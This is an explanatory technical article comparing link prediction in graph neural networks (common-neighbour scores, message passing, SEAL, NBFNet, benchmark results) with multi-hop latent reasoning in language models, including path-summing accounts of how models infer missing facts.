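# Multi-hop reasoning in language models compared with link prediction in graph neural networks

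## Predicting missing edges and answering chained questions

Link prediction means predicting which connections are missing from a network, such as a friendship that a social network has not recorded or a paper that two scientists have yet to write together. Multi-hop reasoning means answering a question that takes more than one fact, with each step starting from the result of the last. Computer scientists often use graph neural networks for link prediction, which work directly on the graph, and they study multi-hop reasoning mainly in language models, which learn from text. Both systems must infer a connection that is missing from their data. Because of this similarity, several research groups now describe how language models use facts in terms of graphs. How well that description fits depends a good deal on the kind of connection that is missing.

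### Graphs, triples and held-out edges

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Suppose the nodes are five researchers, Ana, Ben, Chen, Dara and Eli, and an edge joins two of them if they have written a paper together. The edges are Ana–Ben, Ana–Dara, Ben–Chen, Dara–Chen and Dara–Eli. Suppose also that Ben supervised Ana, Chen supervised Ben, and Chen works in Delft.

Co-authorship is mutual and has only one kind, so a plain line can record it. Supervision has a direction, and employment is a different relation. Computer scientists record facts like these in a knowledge graph, which is a set of triples, each with a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Chen, works in, Delft). The entities (people, towns, anything with a name) are the nodes, and the relation is the label on the edge. Real knowledge graphs are much bigger. FB15K-237, a research dataset derived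 from Google's Freebase, has 310,116 triples over 14,505 entities and 237 relations, according to Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*.

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004), in *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, defined link prediction as predicting which edges will appear in a network by a later date, given a snapshot of it now. They distinguished this from finding existing but unobserved links in a static network. Later authors tend to call both problems link prediction. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on GNN-based Link Prediction*, define the task using the set of all true edges and the subset that has been observed. Given the observed graph, the program has to classify candidate pairs of nodes as true or false, or give each pair a probability.

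Experimenters can score a prediction only if they know the answer, so they hide some known edges, called held-out edges, from the program. *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the experimenter divides the observed edges into three parts that do not overlap. The program trains on the network formed by the first part, the experimenter uses the second to set the program's parameters, and the third stays hidden until the predictions are scored. Experimenters can divide co-author data by date. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg gave their programs physics collaborations from 1994 to 1996 and tested them on the new ones from 1997 to 1999.

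False examples are harder to find than true ones, because no dataset records that two people will never collaborate. Ana and Chen may have no edge between them because they are a bad match, or only because they have not worked together yet. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to sample pairs without an edge and treat them as false. The choice of sample matters a lot, since a model that does well against absurd pairs can still do badly against plausible ones.

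To predict missing edges, a graph neural network (GNN) computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each node. It does this by repeatedly combining each node's vector with its neighbours' vectors, which is called message passing. It then scores a pair of nodes from their two vectors.

### Language models, hops and bridges

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Next-token training runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The first and largest round of this training is called pretraining. The model also learns facts in this way. To predict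 how "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" continues, it needs to have Virginia Woolf's name stored in some form. Training on text that mentions Chen's job in Delft therefore has an effect a little like adding a triple, although the model contains no list of triples.

The facts a model learned in training form a graph in its weights (parameters), while the facts a user supplies in the prompt form a graph in the input. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the phrase "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". If the prompt also states that Stevie Wonder sang the song and that Lula is his mother, the model can complete the phrase from the prompt. Without those statements, it has to recall both facts.

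A hop is one fact used to reach an answer, or one edge followed in a graph. The phrase "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" takes two hops, from the song to its singer and from the singer to his mother. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, which the answer depends on but the question does not mention. Yang and colleagues treat each relation as a function, so the answer is mother(singer(Superstition)), and the inner function must be evaluated before the outer one.

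*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to answer such a question, explicit and implicit reasoning. In explicit reasoning, the model writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps. Once it has written "The singer is Stevie Wonder", the bridge entity is part of the text it reads for the next step, and only a one-hop question remains. In implicit reasoning, more often called latent reasoning, the model writes nothing before the answer, so it has to get from question to answer within the network's fixed number of layers. Latent reasoning is the closer parallel to a GNN, which also goes from input to score without writing anything down.

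### Three kinds of question

*Where does Ben's supervisor work?* Ben's supervisor is Chen, and Chen works in Delft. This is a chained question: it names every relation to follow, in order, and leaves out only the bridge entity. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, write the general rule as

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) imply (h, r₁, r₂, t),

where h is the head entity, b the bridge, t the tail, and r₁ and r₂ the two relations. Here h is Ben, b is Chen and t is Delft. There is one wrinkle. The fact on record is that Chen supervised Ben, and the question travels from Ben to Chen. A program that holds the graph can follow an edge backwards without trouble. With a language model that read the fact in one direction only, this is less certain.

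*Who is Ana's academic grandparent?* The answer is Chen, the supervisor of Ana's supervisor. In English the question looks about as easy as the one about Ben, because the word "grandparent" gives the rule away. Suppose the relation had the label R17 instead. A system would then have to see the R17 edges of many other people alongside their supervision edges, notice that R17 always leads from a student to the supervisor's supervisor, and apply the pattern to Ana:

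(Ana, R17, Chen) ← (Ana, has supervisor, Ben) and (Ben, has supervisor, Chen).

Five researchers are too few to learn this from, so the example needs a larger graph around them. This sort of edge is a deducible edge, meaning that it follows from stated edges by a rule the model has to discover. Wang, Tan and colleagues built their experiments on such edges. They replaced the names of entities and relations with random numbers so that the wording could not reveal a rule, and in their artificial graphs they made sure that every held-out triple followed from the training triples. They also point out that this is harder than answering a chained question, because the model must both join two relations end to end and find out which single relation the pair amounts to.

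The rules in an artificial graph hold because the experimenter put them there, but rules in real data are often only tendencies. Wang, Tan and colleagues give the example of a rule that a place lies wherever its neighbour lies. This is a decent guess about which continent a country is in, but it fails for Greece, which borders Turkey. A held-out triple from a graph like FB15K-237 may follow strictly from the other triples or may only be likely given them, and the dataset doesn't label which.

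Chen looks like the best guess for Ana's next co-author, having written with both of her existing ones, Ben and Dara. Eli has only Dara in common with her. Both are probable edges, which the graph makes more or less likely but does not imply. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg mention the scientist who moves to a new institution and starts working with someone there, for reasons that no network of past papers contains. In their data, a random guess at a new pair was right between 0.15 and 0.48 percent of the time, and several measures of closeness in the network did 40 to 50 times better. Even fifty times the higher figure is only 24 percent, so most guesses were still wrong. Huang and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict Academic Collaboration?*, studied AI researchers in three periods between 2004 and 2023 and found that 78.6 to 82.7 percent of new collaborations joined people with no co-author in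 common.

The known facts determine where Ben's supervisor works and, given the rule, who Ana's academic grandparent is, but they do not determine her next co-author. This affects what counts as an error. Naming Eli as Ana's academic grandparent is an error. But a system that ranks Chen first for her next paper may have made a good forecast even if she then writes with Eli, so one can judge it only over many pairs, by how high it ranks the true edges.

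### How the two vocabularies line up

The comparison predates current language models, although it extends further with them. In 2004, when many language models were little more than tables of word counts, Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg likened link prediction to estimating how often two words will occur together when they never did in the training text. They also borrowed a method from language modeling, estimating whether x will link to y by checking whether the nodes most similar to x already do.

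| In a language model | In link prediction | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Node | A node has a single identity. In text one person may have several names, and several people may share one. |
| Stated fact | Edge | A graph lists an edge once. Text may repeat a fact thousands of times, mention it once, or get it wrong. |
| Unstated fact | Held-out edge | The experimenter hid the edge and knows that it is gone. With text from the whole web, it is hard to be sure that nobody ever stated the fact. |
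| Training text | Observed graph | A GNN normally still has the observed graph when it makes its prediction. A language model has its weights and the prompt. |

Graph data can also contain errors. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg identified authors by first initial and surname, so two different people called J. Smith would have become one node. The match between unstated fact and held-out edge is the weakest of the four, because it doesn't distinguish between the three kinds of question. A graph could well contain the relations "academic grandparent" and "co-author", so a missing one is a missing edge in the ordinary sense. But few knowledge graphs would have a relation for "town where one's supervisor works". The answer to a chained question is the node at the end of a path whose edges are all already present, so a program with access to the graph would look it up rather than predict it.

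Researchers can make the correspondence closer by training small language models from scratch only on facts from a graph. Wang, Tan and colleagues used triples alone, while Wang, Yue and colleagues added a portion of the two-hop facts that follow from the triples. This lets experimenters control the form of each fact and know exactly which facts are missing. But it also means that much of the cleanest evidence comes from models that were never trained on ordinary sentences, and applying the findings to models trained on most of the web requires further argument.

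### Four views and four points of dispute

*Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models* (Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model infers a missing edge by adding up the paths that connect the two entities in its training data. A path counts for more when it is more probable and when the model gives more weight to the rule it follows.

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) emphasize where the model places entities in its internal vector space. Entities connected in the graph, even through several edges, end up close together, so comparing their positions can replace a long chain of steps.

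Wang, Yue and colleagues described chained answers as successive lookups, as did Zhang, Wang and colleagues more recently in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). In this view, the lower layers of the network find the bridge entity, and the upper layers then have to apply the second relation to it.

Huang and Kim think language models predict links from facts about the nodes: what two researchers work on, where they are, and how much they have published. Such a model uses different information than a program given only a record of who has co-written papers with whom.

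These views compete less directly than they may seem to, because they came from work on different questions. The idea of summing over paths came from work on deducible edges, the idea of successive lookups from work on chained questions, and the idea of relying on facts about nodes from work on probable edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues had their models find routes through a memorised graph, a task that resembles answering a chained question but without named relations. Two of the views could therefore both be right, each for its own kind of question.

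Four points are in dispute where the two tasks overlap. The first is shortcuts, which are ways to reach the right answer without using the intended facts, such as remembering that two names often occur together or guessing the most common answer. For example, a model may answer "Delft" without having identified Chen.

The number of layers in a GNN limits how many hops information can travel along the graph. Researchers disagree about how tightly a language model's layers limit the number of hops it can reason through latently.

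It is also unclear how much a model's performance depends on whether the graph is stored in its weights or given in its input. A model may handle the same edges well in one place and badly in the other.

The last comparison concerns reversed relations, new entities and changed facts. If Chen moves from Delft to Oslo, one edit to the knowledge graph corrects every path that uses that fact. A language model that had memorised "Delft" as the answer to the question about Ben's supervisor could still give that answer after it had learned of the move.

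## How graph neural networks score a missing edge

The oldest link predictors score each pair of nodes with a fixed formula instead of a neural network. The formula usually counts the neighbours the two nodes share, and the pairs with the highest scores become the predictions. Some of these formulas are still hard to outperform, and a plain graph neural network cannot compute even the simplest of them.

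### Counting shared neighbours

In the example graph, a plain count gives Ana and Chen 2, for Ben and Dara, and Ana and Eli 1, for Dara. The Adamic-Adar score refines the count by giving less credit for a shared neighbour who has many neighbours:

AA(u, v) = Σ 1 / ln d(w)

The sum runs over the shared neighbours w, and d(w) is the degree of w, the number of neighbours it has. Ben has two co-authors and Dara has three, so Ana and Chen score 1/ln 2 + 1/ln 3 = 2.35, and Ana and Eli score 1/ln 3 = 0.91. Ben and Dara have the highest score in the graph, 2.89, because their two shared co-authors have only two co-authors each. A similar measure, resource allocation, uses 1/d(w) instead of 1/ln d(w), which gives well-connected neighbours even less weight.

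All of these formulas give zero to Ben and Eli, who share nobody. The Katz index looks further. It counts walks, which are sequences of edges that may revisit a node, and shrinks the count as the walks get longer:

Katz(u, v) = β × (walks of length 1) + β² × (walks of length 2) + β³ × (walks of length 3) + …

Here β is a number between 0 and 1. Two three-step walks lead from Ben to Eli, one through Ana and Dara, and one through Chen and Dara. With β = 0.1, they add 0.002 to the pair's score.

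Each formula makes an assumption about how edges form, and that assumption can be wrong. Zhang and Chen (2018), in *Link Prediction Based on Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of protein networks, where two proteins that share many partners are less likely to interact. Linked pairs also often have no common neighbours to count. Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2025), in *GNNs Meet Sequence Models Along the Shortest-Path*, report that this is the case for 52 percent of the true test pairs in ogbl-collab, a large co-authorship benchmark.

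### Message passing and the pair score

A GNN learns its scoring rule from the graph. Each node v starts with a vector h₀(v), which holds whatever the dataset records about the node, or the same constant everywhere if it records nothing. Each layer of the network then computes new vectors from the old ones:

hₜ(v) = UPDATE( hₜ₋₁(v), AGGREGATE{ hₜ₋₁(u) : u a neighbour of v } )

AGGREGATE is a function such as a sum or an average, for which the order of the neighbours makes no difference. UPDATE is a small neural network. One simple version of the whole step is

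hₜ(v) = ReLU( A hₜ₋₁(v) + B Σ hₜ₋₁(u) ),

where A and B are matrices of learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After one layer Ana's vector depends on Ben and Dara, and after two it also depends on Chen and Eli. The choice of AGGREGATE matters more than it might seem. If all nodes start out alike, the average of Dara's three neighbours equals the average of Ana's two, so a network that averages loses the number of neighbours. A sum keeps it.

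The network then needs a score for the pair. A common choice is the dot product of the two final vectors, which the function σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

p(u, v) = σ( h(u) · h(v) )

The training examples are known edges and sampled non-edges. Zhang and Chen used equal numbers of each and held out a random 10 percent of the links for testing. For a true edge (u, v) and n sampled non-edges (u′, v′), a typical training loss is

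loss = −log p(u, v) − (1/n) Σ log( 1 − p(u′, v′) ).

Suppose Ben–Chen is the true edge and Ben–Eli the sampled non-edge. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of Ben–Chen and lower that of Ben–Eli. The same weights also score all the other pairs, so a change lasts only if it helps with many of them.

If the Ben–Chen edge stays in the graph while the network learns to predict it, the network can score well by detecting the edge itself, which doesn't help it predict edges that really are missing. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*, therefore delete the edges that directly join the pairs being predicted during training. Zhang and Chen found a less obvious leak. When they added node vectors computed beforehand from the full training graph, those vectors already encoded which training links existed. The network learned to rely on this information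 and did badly on the test links.

### Pairs that a plain network cannot tell apart

In a ring of six nodes with no information about any of them, every node starts with the same vector. Each node also has two neighbours with that vector, so their vectors still match one another after every layer. If the starting value is 1 and each layer sums the neighbours' values, all six nodes go to 2, then 4, then 8.

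In a ring of six nodes numbered in order, nodes 1 and 3 share a neighbour, but nodes 1 and 4, which are opposite each other, share none. A common-neighbour count therefore distinguishes the two pairs. The GNN must give them the same score because nodes 1, 3 and 4 all have the same vector, and adding layers or changing the weights would not separate them.

Message passing correctly gives the six nodes equal vectors, since the nodes are interchangeable, but the pairs are not. *Labeling Trick* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) traces the failure to the order of operations. The network computes a vector for node 3 without reference to node 1, so when it combines their vectors, neither contains information about how the two nodes lie relative to each other. The paper proves that the problem remains even if the network can distinguish every pair of nodes that differ in position.

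Few real graphs are as symmetric as a ring, and node information often breaks the ties, but the weakness still showed up in tests. On ogbl-ppa, a graph of protein associations, Zhang and colleagues measured Hits@100, the share of true test edges that rank in the top 100 when each is compared with the false edges. Adamic-Adar scored 32.45 percent, while a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard plain GNN, scored 18.67 percent. But the GCN did far better than Adamic-Adar on the citation graph ogbl-citation2, so a plain network can evidently use other information to make up for the missing overlap count.

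One remedy is to give every node its own random or learned starting vector. Nodes 3 and 4 then differ, and so do their scores with node 1. But the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4), which have identical surroundings, would also get different scores, so what the network learned from one pair would carry over less well to the other.

### Marking the two nodes

Zhang and colleagues prefer to mark the pair before message passing starts. In the simplest version, the two nodes carry a 1 and all others a 0. If nodes 1 and 3 are marked, node 2 receives a mark from each in the first layer and passes that information back in the second, whereas if nodes 1 and 4 are marked, no node receives both marks. Two layers are enough for the network to count common neighbours this way. *Improving Graph Neural Networks on Multi-node Tasks with the Labeling Trick* (2023) proves that an ordinary GNN can also compute Adamic-Adar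 and resource allocation with these marks, but not without them.

SEAL (Zhang and Chen, 2018) used a richer set of marks before this theory existed. For each candidate pair, it extracts the enclosing subgraph, which contains every node within h hops of either endpoint. It labels each node by its distances to the two endpoints, runs a GNN on the labeled subgraph, and classifies the whole subgraph as "link" or "no link".

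With h = 2, the subgraph for Ana and Chen is the entire example graph. The endpoints get label 1. Ben and Dara, one step from each endpoint, get label 2, and Eli, two steps from each, gets label 5. For the pair Ana and Eli, only Dara gets label 2. Ben, one step from Ana and three from Eli, gets label 4, and Chen gets label 5. The network's input now distinguishes a pair with two shared neighbours from a pair with one.

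Zhang and Chen show that a radius of one or two hops is usually enough to approximate measures like the Katz index, which runs over the entire network. The h-hop subgraph contains every walk of up to 2h + 1 steps between the endpoints, and the Katz index shrinks the contribution of longer walks so quickly that the error from leaving them out falls exponentially as h grows. Their proof requires every node to have fewer than 1/β neighbours, which is 2,000 for a typical setting of β = 0.0005.

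They tested SEAL on eight networks by AUC, the probability that a random true edge scores above a random false one. Random guessing gives 50 percent. On a network of internet routers, SEAL reached 96.4 percent, while none of the eight fixed formulas exceeded 56.4. On a network of US air routes, SEAL scored 96.6 percent and the resource allocation formula scored 95.8. Learning the rule helps most where the usual assumption, that nodes with shared neighbours are likely to be linked, fails. That assumption seems to work well for co-authorship. On the ogbl-collab network, Zhang and colleagues later found that SEAL scored 64.7 percent on Hits@50 and Adamic-Adar scored 64.2.

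SEAL's weakness is the amount of computation it needs, since every candidate pair requires its own subgraph, labels and run of the network. *Can GNNs Learn Link Heuristics?* (2024) lists several successors that take the same approach, including GraIL for knowledge graphs. Zhu and colleagues estimate that GraIL would need about a month to work through the test questions of FB15K-237, the Freebase dataset. A plain GNN took 18 seconds to process the same questions.

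Marking only the source node avoids most of this computation. Suppose node 1 of the ring starts at 1, the other nodes start at 0, and in each round every node adds its neighbours' values to its own. After two rounds, node 1 holds 3, nodes 2 and 6 hold 2, nodes 3 and 5 hold 1, and node 4 still holds 0. A single run has separated all the candidates for node 1 by distance. However, the score may depend on which endpoint is marked. For a mutual relation like co-authorship, Zhu and colleagues run the network once from each endpoint and add the results.

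### NBFNet and the sum over paths

Zhu and colleagues built their Neural Bellman-Ford Network (NBFNet) on this idea of starting from the source. It is named after the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths by extending known routes one edge at a time.

A simple version of the calculation uses a single number for each node instead of a vector. To rank future co-authors for Ana, we give Ana the value 1 and everyone else 0, and give every edge the weight 0.1. At each step a node's new value is 0.1 times the sum of its neighbours' values, plus its own starting value.

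| Step | Ana | Ben | Dara | Chen | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Chen's score of 0.02 is the sum of 0.1 × 0.1 for the path through Ben and 0.1 × 0.1 for the path through Dara. Eli has only the path through Dara and scores 0.01. After two more steps, Chen's score rises to 0.0209 and Eli's to 0.0105, because walks of length four, such as Ana–Ben–Ana–Ben–Chen, now count too.

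In general, the value at v after T steps is a sum over all walks of at most T edges from the source to v, where each walk contributes the product of its edge weights. Every walk to v arrives through some neighbour x. Since aw + bw = (a + b)w, multiplying x's total by the weight of the last edge extends all the walks ending at x together. The procedure therefore doesn't need to list the walks, whose number grows exponentially with length. If all edges have equal weight, the result is the Katz index up to length T.

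NBFNet replaces the numbers with vectors and learns the weights. Take the question of Ana's academic grandparent, with the relation hidden behind the label R17. The network starts with

h₀(v) = q if v is Ana, and 0 otherwise,

where q is a learned vector for the relation R17. Each layer then computes

hₜ(v) = AGGREGATE( { MESSAGE( hₜ₋₁(x), w(r, q) ) : (x, r, v) an edge into v } together with h₀(v) ).

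In the simplest case, MESSAGE multiplies two vectors entry by entry and AGGREGATE adds the results. The edge weight w(r, q) = Wᵣ q + bᵣ depends on the edge's relation r and on the relation in the question. After one layer, Ben's vector is q multiplied by the weight for "has supervisor". After two layers, Chen's vector is q multiplied by that weight twice. A small network f then turns each node's vector into a probability, p(v) = σ( f(h(v)) ), so one run produces a score for Chen, Dara, Delft and every other entity in the graph.

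Training on other people's R17 edges adjusts the weights until two supervision edges in a row lead to a high score and other combinations lead to low ones, so no one has to supply the rule. The weights can also differ between layers, so the network can tell a father's mother from a mother's father.

The network that Zhu and colleagues tested departs from an exact sum because it has nonlinear functions between the layers, and its best version of AGGREGATE combines several ways of pooling the messages. They say they have no guarantee about how far these changes take it from the path formula, but the changes seem to improve the ranking. On FB15K-237 they measured mean reciprocal rank (MRR), an average that counts 1 for a right answer in first place, 1/2 for second place and so on. DRUM, an earlier method that uses plain sums and products, scored 0.343, and NBFNet scored 0.415.

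Paths still explain much of how the network makes predictions. Zhu and colleagues estimated which paths contributed most to a prediction by measuring how it changed with each edge. For the prediction that the film *Pearl Harbor* is in Japanese, one of the top two paths led from the film to an actor, from the actor to Japan, and from Japan to its official language. An actor's country often but not always indicates a film's language, so the path shows how the prediction could go wrong. Adding layers, which lets the network use longer paths, helped up to a point. MRR rose from 0.345 with two layers to 0.415 with six, but only to 0.416 with eight.

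### The relation in the question

Earlier GNNs for knowledge graphs, such as RGCN, had a separate message function for each relation, but they computed one vector per node and used the question's relation only when scoring the pair. In *A Theory of Link Prediction via Relational Weisfeiler-Leman on Knowledge Graphs*, Huang, Ceylan and colleagues (2023) contrast this with conditional message passing, in which every node's vector depends from the start on both the source and the question's relation. The model can then give a supervision edge a lot of weight when the question is about academic grandparents and very little when it is about towns.

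Huang and colleagues show that NBFNet belongs to a larger class of conditional networks. They prove that networks in this class can distinguish as many pairs as a colouring procedure that repeatedly recolours each pair according to the relations and colours around it. They attribute NBFNet's good results to this ability, and argue that other networks in the class can match it without following the Bellman-Ford algorithm so closely. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on FB15K-237, NBFNet had an MRR of 0.415, compared with 0.273 for RGCN, but it still put the right entity first for only 32 percent of the questions.

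To let the network follow edges backwards, Zhu and colleagues add a reversed copy of every triple, with its own inverse relation.

### Recent benchmark results

The figures so far come from 2018 to 2021. Newer comparisons often use the HeaRT evaluation protocol, which ranks each true edge against false ones chosen to be plausible. Ferrini and colleagues ran or collected HeaRT results for a range of models, including their own SP4LP, which runs a plain GNN once and then feeds the vectors along the shortest path between two nodes into a sequence model. NCN and MPLP, two other recent designs, also add information about the pair after or alongside ordinary message passing. NCN combines the vectors of the common neighbours, and MPLP estimates overlap counts from random vectors.

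| MRR under HeaRT, percent | Cora (citations) | ogbl-collab (co-authorship) | ogbl-ppa (proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 16.61 | 6.09 | 26.94 |
| SEAL | 10.67 | 6.43 | 29.71 |
| NBFNet | 13.56 | out of memory | out of memory |
| NCN | 14.66 | 5.09 | 35.06 |
| MPLP | 12.57 | 6.79 | 41.40 |
| SP4LP | 28.84 | 9.46 | 36.45 |

The plain GCN beats SEAL, NBFNet, NCN and MPLP on Cora, although in theory it can distinguish fewer pairs. One likely reason is that Cora includes information about each paper's text, which is already enough to distinguish most nodes. On the protein graph, the models with overlap information are ahead again. SP4LP leads on Cora by a wide margin, but its results there vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.45 points.

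The choice of false examples affects measured performance more than most changes of model do. *Plain Transformers are Surprisingly Powerful Link Predictors* (Truong, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists results under both the older protocol and HeaRT, which use the same training data. On ogbl-citation2, SEAL's MRR is 86.93 percent under the older protocol and 20.60 percent under HeaRT. On Cora, the ranking of models also changes. NBFNet scores higher than the GCN with the older protocol's easier false examples, though the difference is within the noise, and clearly lower with HeaRT's harder ones.

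### What the network reads and what it stores

NBFNet reads the edges from the graph each time it runs, while its weights store what it learned about how edges combine. In the small worked example, deleting the edge between Dara and Chen removes one of the two paths from Ana to Chen, so Chen's value after two steps drops from 0.02 to 0.01 at the next run, without retraining.

NBFNet also uses the same weights for every node. No parameter belongs to Ana or to Delft, so the trained network can work on entities that were not in its training data, as Zhu (2024) stresses in *Learning Representations for Reasoning*. Sharing weights also keeps the network small. On FB15K-237, NBFNet has about 3 million parameters, while TransE, which learns a separate vector for each entity, has 30 million. However, each relation has its own learned weights, so NBFNet has none for a relation that was absent from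 its training.

Some GNNs, such as Refined-GAE, give each node its own learned vector and then pass messages as usual. Truong and colleagues list Refined-GAE's Hits@100 on ogbl-ppa under the older protocol as 78.41 percent, compared with 48.80 for SEAL and 29.57 for a GCN. Only their own transformer-based predictor, PENCIL, scores higher in their comparison. Storing information about each node can clearly help when the test involves the same nodes as the training, but a node that joins the graph later has no such vector until someone trains one.

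## The view that language models infer edges by summing over paths

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues propose that a language model sums over paths much as NBFNet does, except that it learned the paths during training and stores them only in its weights. If this is right, the model is literally doing link prediction.

The evidence comes from two papers with Xinyi Wang as first author, the 2024 paper and a later one by Wang, Tan and colleagues. Both are mainly about deducible edges.

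### The path ranking algorithm

The proposal takes its formula from the path ranking algorithm, which Lao, Mitchell and Cohen applied to a large knowledge base in 2011. The algorithm uses random walks, which start at a node and repeatedly move to a randomly chosen neighbour. For each sequence of relations, it computes the chance that a walk from the head entity follows that sequence and ends at the candidate tail. It then learns from known edges how much weight to give each sequence. For example, a walk from a person to a birthplace and on to its country is good evidence of nationality but poor evidence of the person's employer. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) describes later versions that weight the walks differently, add rules learned from web text, or replace the random steps with a directed search.

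Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues write the score of a candidate e₂, given the head entity e₁ and the relation r, as

S(e₂ | e₁, r) = Σ wᵣ(h) P(e₂ | e₁, h).

The sum is over rules h, each a sequence of relations. P(e₂ | e₁, h) is the chance that a random walk from e₁ follows the rule and ends at e₂, and wᵣ(h) is the rule's weight for the relation r. The chance of a single path is the product of the chances of its steps, and if several paths follow the same rule, their chances add up.

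Suppose the question is who Ana's academic grandparent is, with the relation again hidden behind the label R17. Ana has three outgoing edges, one to Ben as her supervisor and one each to Ben and Dara as co-authors. Ben also has three, one to Chen as his supervisor and one each to Ana and Chen as co-authors. Dara has three, to her co-authors Ana, Chen and Eli. Each two-step path from Ana therefore has a chance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The weights in this table are only illustrative.

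| Rule | Weight for R17 | Ends at Chen | Ends at Ana | Ends at Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervisor, supervisor | 1.0 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| co-author, supervisor | 0.4 | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| supervisor, co-author | 0.2 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| co-author, co-author | 0.1 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.200** | **0.044** | **0.011** |

The rule "co-author, supervisor" has some weight because it also often leads to the right person, since people often write papers with their supervisors. Without weights, the sums are 5/9 for Chen, 3/9 for Ana and 1/9 for Eli. Chen still comes first, but that depends on Chen's papers with Ben and Dara. If Chen had written with neither, a two-step walk would end at Ana with probability 1/2, at Chen with 1/3 and at Eli with 1/6. Ana would then come first in the unweighted sum, as her own academic grandparent, while Chen would still come first in the weighted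 sum, by 0.233 to 0.067.

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues get the weights from the graph. For each relation, they search for paths between pairs that the relation already joins and keep the rules that occur often enough. They then use logistic regression to fit the weights so that the score separates true triples of that relation from triples of other relations. NBFNet instead computes the weight of a path from the weights of its edges.

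### Language models trained on random walks

The language model in the 2024 experiments was GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI design with 124 million parameters. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues started it from random weights, so it had no prior training on English, and gave each entity and relation its own token. They wrote each triple as a sentence of three tokens and a full stop, and each random walk through the graph as a paragraph of these sentences. A walk from Ana might read "Ana has-supervisor Ben. Ben has-supervisor Chen. Chen works-in Delft." They trained the model on these paragraphs by ordinary next-token prediction. To test it, they gave it the head entity and relation of a triple missing from the graph, and it had to predict the tail as the next token.

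They did this with five knowledge graphs. Countries has 227 places and only two relations, "located in" and "neighbour of". UMLS holds medical knowledge, with 135 entities and 49 relations, and Kinship records family relations among 104 members of an Aboriginal Australian community. The other two are FB15K-237 and NELL-995, a larger graph of 75,492 entities that a program compiled from the web.

When the training walks have a maximum length of one, the model trains only on isolated triples. Accuracy rose a lot when the maximum increased to five, but on most graphs it fell slightly once the walks became too long. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues say this drop probably happened because a long walk puts many unrelated facts next to each other.

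The Countries test questions require a path of exactly three steps. Models trained on shorter walks still answered some correctly, so they seem to have joined facts from different walks. However, guessing a common region would also produce some right answers. The path formula did badly when limited to fewer than three steps.

### Comparing the two sets of predictions

To compare the model with the formula, Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues turn the scores into probabilities. They divide each score by a constant, 0.01, which brings it to the scale of the model's own raw scores, then exponentiate the results and normalise them to add up to one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how far the model's distribution Q is from the formula's distribution P:

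KL(P, Q) = Σ P(e) ln( P(e) / Q(e) ).

The sum runs over all entities e, and the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. Suppose the formula gives Chen 0.8 and Eli 0.2. A model that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 has a divergence of 0.026, and one that gives them 0.5 each has a divergence of 0.193. KL divergence depends on the whole distribution, so it can be above zero even when two predictors have the same first choice.

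They computed it for Countries and UMLS, the two graphs that needed the least computation, with walks and rules of up to ten steps. The weighted sum was generally closer to the language model than the unweighted one. On Countries, the unweighted sum moved further from the model as they allowed longer rules, because long paths there mostly add noise and the unweighted sum counts them in full. The weighted sum's distance from the model levelled off, probably because it gave these paths little weight. The model also stayed accurate when trained on longer walks, and its distribution moved closer to the weighted sum. This suggests that the model had also learned which kinds of path to discount. The result is more impressive because the rule weights come from the graph alone and were not fitted to the model.

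The results on UMLS fit this view less well. Weighting made only a small difference, and the language model was more accurate than both sums, so it cannot have been computing exactly this formula. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues suggest that the weight of a rule should also depend on the head entity. For example, the rule "co-author, supervisor" would predict the academic grandparent well for a student who writes only with her supervisor, but poorly for a professor with fifty co-authors. The formula gives the rule the same weight in both cases, while the model may have learned to distinguish them.

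### Missing edges from single triples

Wang, Tan and colleagues trained language models only on isolated triples, which would teach a model very little if it could add up only paths that it had read as connected text. Their paper first appeared in 2025, and the version published at ICML in 2026 covers models built like Meta's Llama, with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each test consisted of 1,000 questions about missing edges. The model was given a head entity and a relation and had to choose the tail from ten options. Random guessing gets 10 percent right, and many of the nine wrong options are easy to rule out because they are random entities.

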